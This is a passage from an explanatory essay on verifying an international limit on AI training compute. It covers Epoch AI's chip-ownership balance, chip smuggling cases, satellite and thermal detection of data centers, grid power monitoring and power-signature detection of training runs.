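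The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that it estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage. It then divides the chips among owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use the results for a balance:

| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
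| Sold | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese buyers as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

These figures are labeled as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches the first row. The number of physical chips is different, so an inspector counting processors in a rack would need to know their models before comparing the count with the balance.

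The table's ownership data run to the end of 2025, and manufacturers have shipped many more chips since. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. Use differs from ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use.

A few owners hold most of the 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world total, or roughly 13 million H100-equivalents. A government could ask these five companies where their chips are.

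Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million to smaller companies, leaving on the order of a million. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it depends on a guess about how much more tracing would achieve. The records alone are consistent with a larger number.

A million H100s in one place would also be hard to hide. The chips alone would draw 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI says a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the site would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A cheater with that many chips would probably divide them among several sites.

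Even a small share of the "other" category could matter, because it could include a leading AI developer in an industry where few people would look first. At one time, only four other companies in China, all of them large technology companies, had as many AI chips as High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that started DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

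### An owner is not a location

The formula at the start of this section subtracts chips that someone has located, but the published balance subtracts chips with a known owner. Far fewer chips have a publicly known location. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the data centers holding only 15 percent of the total, about 3 million H100-equivalents. That leaves 17 million with no published location, although most of their owners could presumably supply one. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a broader search would find more.

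Gaps also arise because chips are counted before they are running. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker records the revenue, which may happen when the chip reaches a company that assembles servers. The server must then be delivered and installed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation, so it estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million, nearly as many as the entire untraced remainder, would have been in storage, in transit or in unfinished data centers, without anyone necessarily hiding them.

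The total omits chips that a manufacturer has made but not yet sold. An agreement would have to count those too, because a government could take them straight from the warehouse.

The balance also subtracts nothing for retired chips. This matters little so far, because Epoch AI's ownership data start in 2022 and most of the chips are fairly new, but it will matter more as they wear out. If owners scrapped a million chips a year and falsely reported another 100,000 as scrapped, verifiers who relied on the paperwork would remove all 1.1 million from the count. To catch the false reports, they would need to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least collect the remains.

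### One percent is 200,000 chips

A 1 percent error in the 20.2 million total is 202,000 H100-equivalents. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP took 29 days on 10,000 H100s. On 202,000, the same run would take about a day and a half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and a 1 percent error could hide more than 12,000 clusters of that size.

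Errors larger than 1 percent are hard to avoid when the estimate starts from revenue. In a hypothetical example, a company earns $100 billion from AI chips. It sold 4 million chips if the average price was $25,000, but about 3.7 million if the price was $27,000. A $2,000 error in the price therefore changes the estimate by about 300,000 chips.

An error in the estimated total changes the gap less if the same error also affects the traced holdings. If the true total is 5 percent higher than 20.2 million and the traced holdings are correct, the gap grows from 4.5 million to 5.5 million. But if an analyst has underestimated everyone's chips by 5 percent, the traced holdings rise as well, and the gap grows only to 4.7 million. Epoch AI warns that its uncertainties about the total and about each company's share are linked in this way, so adding up the error ranges would exaggerate the uncertainty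 in the gap.

Factory records would help much more with future chips than with existing ones. Under the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, verifiers would follow each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If this worked, the number of hidden chips could not grow after the agreement began. Verifiers would then have to search only for chips that had disappeared earlier, using records that were not kept for a treaty.

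### The TSMC die in a Huawei processor

The closest real examples of hidden AI chips involve violations of US export controls, not of a treaty. China never agreed to those controls, and reselling the chips inside China is legal.

In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart and sells its findings to the industry, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor. Each manufacturer's process leaves characteristic shapes and dimensions in the silicon, which analysts can see under an electron microscope. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the die, although American rules had barred it from supplying Huawei since 2020.

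Like the whale meat in Japanese shops, the die might have been old stock, since TSMC had legally made an earlier Ascend processor before the ban. TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC could compare it with its own orders. The die matched a design that TSMC was making for Sophgo, another Chinese company. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

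In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, it added Sophgo to its trade blacklist and issued the foundry due diligence rule, which requires chip factories to presume that an advanced die is a restricted AI chip unless an approved company or other evidence shows otherwise. IFP reports that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies through shell companies, and that the US government was considering a $1 billion fine against TSMC. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two dies, so two million dies could make up to a million processors.

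TechInsights needed only one processor to expose the breach, but could not tell from it how many others existed. That information was in TSMC's order books, but a material balance based on them would have counted every die correctly but assigned the dies to the wrong company. To prevent this, verifiers would have to check who was behind each customer or follow the dies after they left the factory.

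### Servers that went somewhere else

Smugglers have also obtained finished chips. The largest indictment involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the US Justice Department accused them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to an unnamed intermediary, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

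According to prosecutors, Company-1 was buying far more servers than it could store or use. The Commerce Department had put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the indictment made the case public. An outsider with sales records and a good estimate of Company-1's data-center space could have noticed the same mismatch. But the charges are still allegations, and $510 million is a much firmer figure for what arrived in China than $2.5 billion.

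Bloomberg journalists applied a small material balance to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 processors, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

This is probably the closest anyone has publicly come to using the method a treaty would need. It worked because the journalists had two counts of the same company's chips, one at the border and one at the sites. But the gap does not prove that 50,000 processors went to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's own calculations allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

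Smaller cases surfaced in other ways. A broker who called himself William was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company when its size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was installed properly. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) used procurement records to identify Chinese institutions seeking restricted chips. One contract, at Minzu University of China, was for a facial recognition server in a "smart classroom" project. Fortune (2026) described a case that May against three more suspects as part of a growing list, despite corporate compliance programs meant to catch such sales.

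### Estimating the smuggling that nobody saw

Public allegations of chip smuggling through 2025 cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first discounts this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up for smuggling that escaped notice. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The plausible range is very wide. Without the discount, 282,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent came to light and 2.8 million if 10 percent did.

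The second method estimates sales inside China, where dealers can advertise because the trade is legal. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 distributors. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 were active that year and that each sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total to allow for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined them and estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

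The two results agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Their ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one result was badly wrong, and a few of the same cases appear in the evidence for both. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). That estimate is not fully independent either, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

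Epoch AI's ownership data leave smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. Nvidia still sold them, so they should be in the 20.2 million, attributed to other owners. If all 660,000 were in the "other" category, they would make up about a fifth of it. But some may be in the 15.7 million that analysts consider traced, because a sales record shows who bought a chip but not whether the buyer still has it.

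### How much could a careful government hide?

Smugglers mostly want to make money, and many of them advertise, but a government preparing to cheat on an agreement could be more patient. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to estimate how much such a government could hide. It made the estimate for *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario's recommended path, Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can inspect.

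The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States enforces the deal competently. It estimates that China would then hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, and it puts an 80 percent probability on that range. Those percentages of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 283,000 H100-equivalents, but the scenario takes place later, when they would mean many more chips.

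Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, outlines the search method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The largest data centers are too big and use too much power to hide, so investigators would find those first. They would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander says this should locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. He treats the other 1.5 percent, which is close to the top of the supplement's range, as the amount a cheater might keep.

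The past record suggests that this may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is twice the top of the range, and if it is right, more than half of the smuggled chips never appeared in a public allegation. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI's estimate covers two years, 2024 and 2025, whereas the supplement assumes that diversion starts one year before the deal. Intelligence agencies may also know about shipments that journalists don't. But a limit of 1.4 percent seems to require much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

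In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations. Friedman says the plan seeks to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, even though, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The objection about declarations is strongest for chips made in China. The United States could check Chinese declarations of Nvidia chips against American companies' sales records, but for SMIC's past production it would depend mainly on Chinese records and its own intelligence.

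People also disagree about how dangerous a small hidden stock would be. In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts by 2040 without being detected. Critics reply that someone might find a far more efficient way to train AI, which would make even a few thousand chips dangerous. The defender answers that researchers have long tried and failed to copy the brain's efficiency. That is some evidence that such a discovery is hard, but counting chips offers no protection if someone makes it.

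A hidden project's chips may wear out before it gains a decisive advantage. Alexander says a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain one, while a commenter on *AI 2040* says most AI chips may break after about five years of use. If both are right, the project would have to replace its chips at least once, and by then inspectors would be watching the factories.

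## Seeing AI data centers from above and through the power grid

Sales records can show that AI chips are missing, but somebody still has to find the building that holds them. Big data centers are fairly easy to recognize in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. Those that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for very roughly 10,000 H100s, start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters, down to a couple of servers, but investigators need the power company's help to get them.

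### Finding a data center in a satellite image

Epoch AI, whose estimates underlie the published chip balance, also keeps a public map of AI data centers. Its researchers usually start from a cue such as a company announcement, a news story or a permit, much like the exiles' tip about Natanz, and seldom discover a site by scanning images alone. For example, The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and they read that some of these were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found a group of large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Occasionally they find sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio and noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

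A data center and a warehouse can have the same size and the same flat white roof, so analysts look at what surrounds the building. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or along the walls, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building and have no fans. There is also normally a substation, which in the United States looks like a gray slab covered with metal boxes and cables, but in China is often inside its own building. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a warehouse mainly has trucks and loading areas around its edges.

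Older images show when construction started and how it progressed. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten meters per pixel, which is sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were finished. Counting fans takes about 30 centimeters per pixel, and those images aren't free. Commercial prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, imaging a country the size of Iran once would cost $24 million, so here too investigators need cues about where to look.

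Analysts can also check a company's statements against a series of images. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, due to be running by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. FAS compared this with an image from April 3, in which part of the foundation was still bare ground. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

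### From fans to megawatts to chips

Since a data center's power ends up as heat, the size of its cooling system indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

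total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

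At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts using standard industry figures.

Few estimates are that close. Under the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's figure was 77 to 118 percent of it. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

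Confusing two kinds of cooling equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was absurd for a building of that size. A mistake that led to a believable number would have been harder to catch.

The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, for a total of about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s.

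Outsiders usually don't know which chips a data center contains, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner has recently been buying. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power on Epoch AI's list, at 1,037 megawatts, but an estimated computing capacity of only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, has 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. That is about 50 percent more computing per megawatt, so an analyst who guessed the wrong chip could be off by that much.

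### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

In November 2025, the map covered 15 percent of AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, it had 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of deployed capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

Most of the missing computing power is probably not hidden, since the researchers prioritize the largest sites, know the United States best and mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024. But even at the top of the range, a fifth of the world's AI computing power would have no published location. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together be significant.

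Some large sites are also hard to assess from images. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Images also don't show who is renting a data center, and rental terms are often secret, so a forbidden training run could take place in a building whose owner and size are publicly known.

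### Why images fail below 10 megawatts

In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images as showing a data center or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four sites are a small sample. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. An investigator also needs to know how many ordinary buildings the program mistakes for data centers, which by Bayes' rule matters at least as much as whether it recognizes every large one.

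Still, there are physical reasons to expect images to fail somewhere around that size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of facility. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 megawatts of heat. Engineers usually do that with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks odd.

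Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they look the same as those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3 percent of US commercial buildings, or some 177,000, have central chillers, so a detection program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce almost 1,800 false alarms. At 100 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of commercial buildings, leaving nothing distinctive to see. Photographs from aircraft would show the same ordinary equipment in more detail.

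Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one piece of public research, and that intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller sites.

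The conversion from megawatts to chips is also rough. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt per H100, but with cooling and other equipment each H100 needs closer to 1.6 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power about 6,000 of them. If the data center used newer chips like those at Colossus 2, the same 10 megawatts could power the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s.

These are large numbers for an agreement meant to limit training. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. The draft agreement would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower than the smallest cluster that images can reveal.

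### The hot turbines in Memphis

A thermal camera records heat, so it can sometimes show whether anything inside a finished building is running, which an ordinary photograph can't. In 2025, an environmental group used one to show that xAI was generating electricity in Memphis, Tennessee, with turbines that had no permit.

xAI had opened its first Colossus data center there in 2024, before the local utility could supply enough power, and had brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. In January 2025, it applied for air permits for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, then arranged a flight over the site. The aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, as Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reported. Thermal images from April showed that 33 of them were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center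 Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025).

The thermal images mattered because they showed that turbines were running, and a company can otherwise say that extra turbines are spares or not yet connected. Published accounts disagree about whether xAI already had a permit for 15 turbines that spring or had only applied for one. In either case, at least 18 of the hot turbines had no permit.

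After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July 2025 local regulators approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 showed 12. FAS credits images with bringing xAI back within its legal limits, and they may well have helped at that site. But in Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said the group had hoped the health department would step in and "that never happened."

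### What regulators and courts did in Mississippi

xAI also installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Floodlight, a nonprofit news organization, flew a drone with a thermal camera there and found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running. The US Environmental Protection Agency had ruled that such turbines need a state permit in advance, but Mississippi's regulators did not enforce this, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities*.

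The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when regulators don't act. In 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over 27 turbines in Southaven (Earthjustice, *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*). In June, the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

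On October 19, the federal court in Mississippi let the Justice Department join the case but refused to let it end the suit, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, finding that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources," according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

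One flight was enough to document the Memphis turbines, but the dispute over the company's turbines was still going on a year and a half later. xAI wasn't even hiding Colossus, which was one of the most famous data centers in the world, in a country where private groups can hire an aircraft and go to court. The Justice Department's intervention shows that a government may defend a facility it considers vital even when the evidence against the operator is public, and any AI agreement could face the same problem. The Soviet Union defended its radar at Krasnoyarsk in this way for years.

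An investigator usually can't fly over another country without permission, so thermal evidence would have to come from satellites. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its thermal images show activity by day and night at 3.5 meters per pixel. That resolution should be enough to tell whether a large building or a bank of turbines is warm. It would not help much with finding a small cluster in an ordinary building, because ordinary buildings give off heat anyway.

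### A load that never goes down at night

A strict agreement would therefore cover many clusters that analysts can't recognize from above. Electricity records could expose some of them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether these records could reveal a cluster of just 16 H100s, the largest that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

Such a cluster consists of two servers. A server draws about 80 percent of its rated power, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, so the two draw 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds about 60 percent, for a total of 26 kilowatts. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster uses as much electricity as about 20 homes and would be very noticeable on a residential meter.

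It would be less conspicuous on a business's meter. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses close at night, and a training run doesn't. Analysts measure this with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. Computers that train AI around the clock have one close to 1. Among buildings that use more than 50 kilowatts on average, Parshall found load factors above 0.9 in only 6 out of 796 in a set of real meter readings, and in about 8 out of 492,000 in a computer model of the country's buildings.

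If the share in the real readings held nationwide, about 3,700 buildings would need an explanation, compared with eight under the other result. The 796 buildings weren't chosen to represent the country, so the true number is uncertain, but even 3,700 would be few enough to check in person.

Factories would add more innocent cases. Koopmanschap and Barten list several kinds of customer with a steady load, including refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges, industrial plants that run continuously and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. An agreement would probably have to require operators to declare these mines, because their power use looks much like that of AI data centers.

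### How a Canadian utility found stolen power

Power companies already search for hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from the utility BC Hydro. From police seizures, Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips. The stolen electricity averages 24 kilowatts per site across 4,000 sites, which is within that range.

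BC Hydro found the thefts with an energy balance, which works like a material balance:

unexplained load = power entering a line − power recorded by customers' meters − losses in the wires

In an invented example, 2,000 kilowatts enter a line, customers' meters add up to 1,930, and the wires should lose 40. The remaining 30 kilowatts are going somewhere without a working meter. The utility can narrow down the location by measuring at several points along the line. BC Hydro combined readings from about 9,000 devices on its network with data from customers' meters, and eventually reduced electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

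This is the best precedent for finding small AI clusters through the grid, but it only partly applies. The growers were stealing electricity, so what they used was missing from the meters. A covert AI project that paid its bills would leave no such gap, and an analyst would have to notice something unusual in its meter readings.

Utilities have done that too. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, about a seventh of what a 16-chip cluster needs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over this. Parshall notes that US law protects businesses less strictly than homes against this kind of search, but an agreement that relied on everyone's electricity records would surely face similar lawsuits.

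There is some evidence that utilities could also notice a cluster switching on or off from measurements further up the line. On the California Institute of Technology campus, a measured jump of 26 kilowatts was five to seven times larger than the usual unexplained variation, even during the day. Parshall could find no public data from the meters at the start of utilities' lines, so it is unknown whether this would work as well on an ordinary grid.

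### How many doors an inspector would have to knock on

About 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the United States already use so much electricity that a 16-chip cluster might not stand out in their meter data. Parshall calculates how many random inspections of these sites it would take to find at least one used by a covert project.

Newer training methods let many small clusters share a training run by working alone for a while and exchanging results less often. For example, finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would take about 131 clusters of 16 chips each, or roughly 2,100 chips in all.

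If inspectors choose sites at random, the chance that they miss every one of the clusters is

chance of missing all = (1 − share of sites inspected)^(number of hidden clusters)

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the inspectors need to bring this down to 5 percent:

share inspected = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) = 0.0226

So inspectors have to visit 2.26 percent of the 235,000 sites, which is about 5,300 sites, or 2,650 a year over two years. They would almost certainly miss any particular cluster, but the project stays hidden only if they miss all 131.

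The table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of run. The worst case assumes the project chose its sites to make the inspectors' work as hard as possible.

| Training run | Hidden clusters | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The two larger runs would need well under that number, but the smallest could need nearly 40,000 in the worst case.

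A project in a hurry would not gain much. When the share of sites inspected is small, the calculation reduces to

inspections per year ≈ 3 × candidate sites ÷ (hidden clusters × years)

Finishing in one year instead of two would take twice as many clusters, so the number of inspections needed each year would stay about the same.

The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, they would need about 5,300 visits a year for the 10^26 run instead of 2,650. Missing them seems a realistic concern, since searching a hospital or a factory for two servers is harder than most safety inspections. But inspectors would rarely have to choose sites entirely at random. They could use tips and purchase records to decide where to look first, and one discovery would probably lead them to people and suppliers connected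 with the other sites.

### A rival would not hand over its grid data

Parshall's conclusion applies only to countries where inspectors can trust the measurements from the grid and from customers' meters. In practice, this means a government looking for violators at home, such as the United States searching for an American company that is breaking the rules, or China searching for a Chinese one.

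Neither could use it against the other, because a government running a covert project would control the power company, could withhold or falsify the readings, and would decide whom the inspectors could visit. The 2,650 inspections a year are random visits to private businesses, which goes far beyond any challenge inspection in an existing arms control treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that power monitoring depends on a utility's cooperation, whereas any country with satellites can use its satellites without asking.

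Domestic monitoring would still help an agreement, because each side would worry about its own companies as well as the other government. But a foreign government would have to trust the results unless the agreement gave it a way to check the meters. The calculation also excludes electricity that never passes through the public grid, as at Memphis and Southaven.

### The rhythm of a training run

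A fast power meter might distinguish a forbidden training run from legal work on the same chips, which satellite images and monthly electricity bills cannot do. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose putting such a meter on the supply to a whole data center, outside the operator's control.

Training a large model repeats the same cycle many times. The chips first compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. Each cycle lasts about a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls at that pace. The power use of a data center that answers users' questions doesn't follow a regular cycle like this, because requests arrive at random and vary in length.

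The rhythm of training drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating processor or a congested network connection can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes. It requires the meter to take only two readings a second.

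When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a verifier who reacted to each alarm would accuse an honest data center nearly three times a day. Combining a full day's readings works much better. The researchers tried eight ways of disguising a run, and the most effective hid it in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of the runs disguised that way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If verifiers watched all 96 sites on Epoch AI's map, that rate would mean about 35 false alarms a year.

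In small-scale experiments, disguising a training run also increased the computing needed to reach the same model quality by 93 to 267 percent. That is a serious burden for a project with a limited number of chips, though nobody has measured the increase for a large model.

All the power readings in the study came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based it on a published model of how training uses power, but they chose the settings for ordinary AI services themselves, without measurements from a real data center. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. Verifiers also need permission to attach the meter. Parshall thinks a utility could detect the same cycle from further along the power line without the data center's permission, but the verifiers would then need the utility's permission instead.

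## Clues from people, publications and released models

A covert AI project needs specialists as well as chips, and specialists have colleagues, employment histories and lists of publications. If the project releases a model, outsiders can examine that too. These traces don't depend on the size of a building, so they could expose a project too small for satellites to find.

### The missing fission papers

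In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a lieutenant in the Soviet air forces, came across recent foreign physics journals. Before the war, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, so he knew who studied nuclear fission and roughly what they should be publishing. Articles on the subject had disappeared, and their usual authors had published nothing new, according to Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov*. Flyorov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

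He was right about the United States and Britain, and he could notice the silence only because he knew the field so well. Part of that silence was the lack of any American response to his own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, points out that Americans may also have ignored it because Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler had given them cause to ignore Soviet physicists.

The war could also have explained much of the silence. Governments censor physics as a precaution, and many physicists had moved to radar and other military work. According to *Georgy Flerov*, Flerov noted the same silence in Germany, which had a fission program but never came close to building a bomb. The missing papers were good evidence of secrecy, but they didn't show how large a project was.

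The Soviet government also had better evidence. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archive's note on a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, says that both the scientists and the intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov came back from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. It is hard to say how much difference his letter made.

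### Silence among AI researchers

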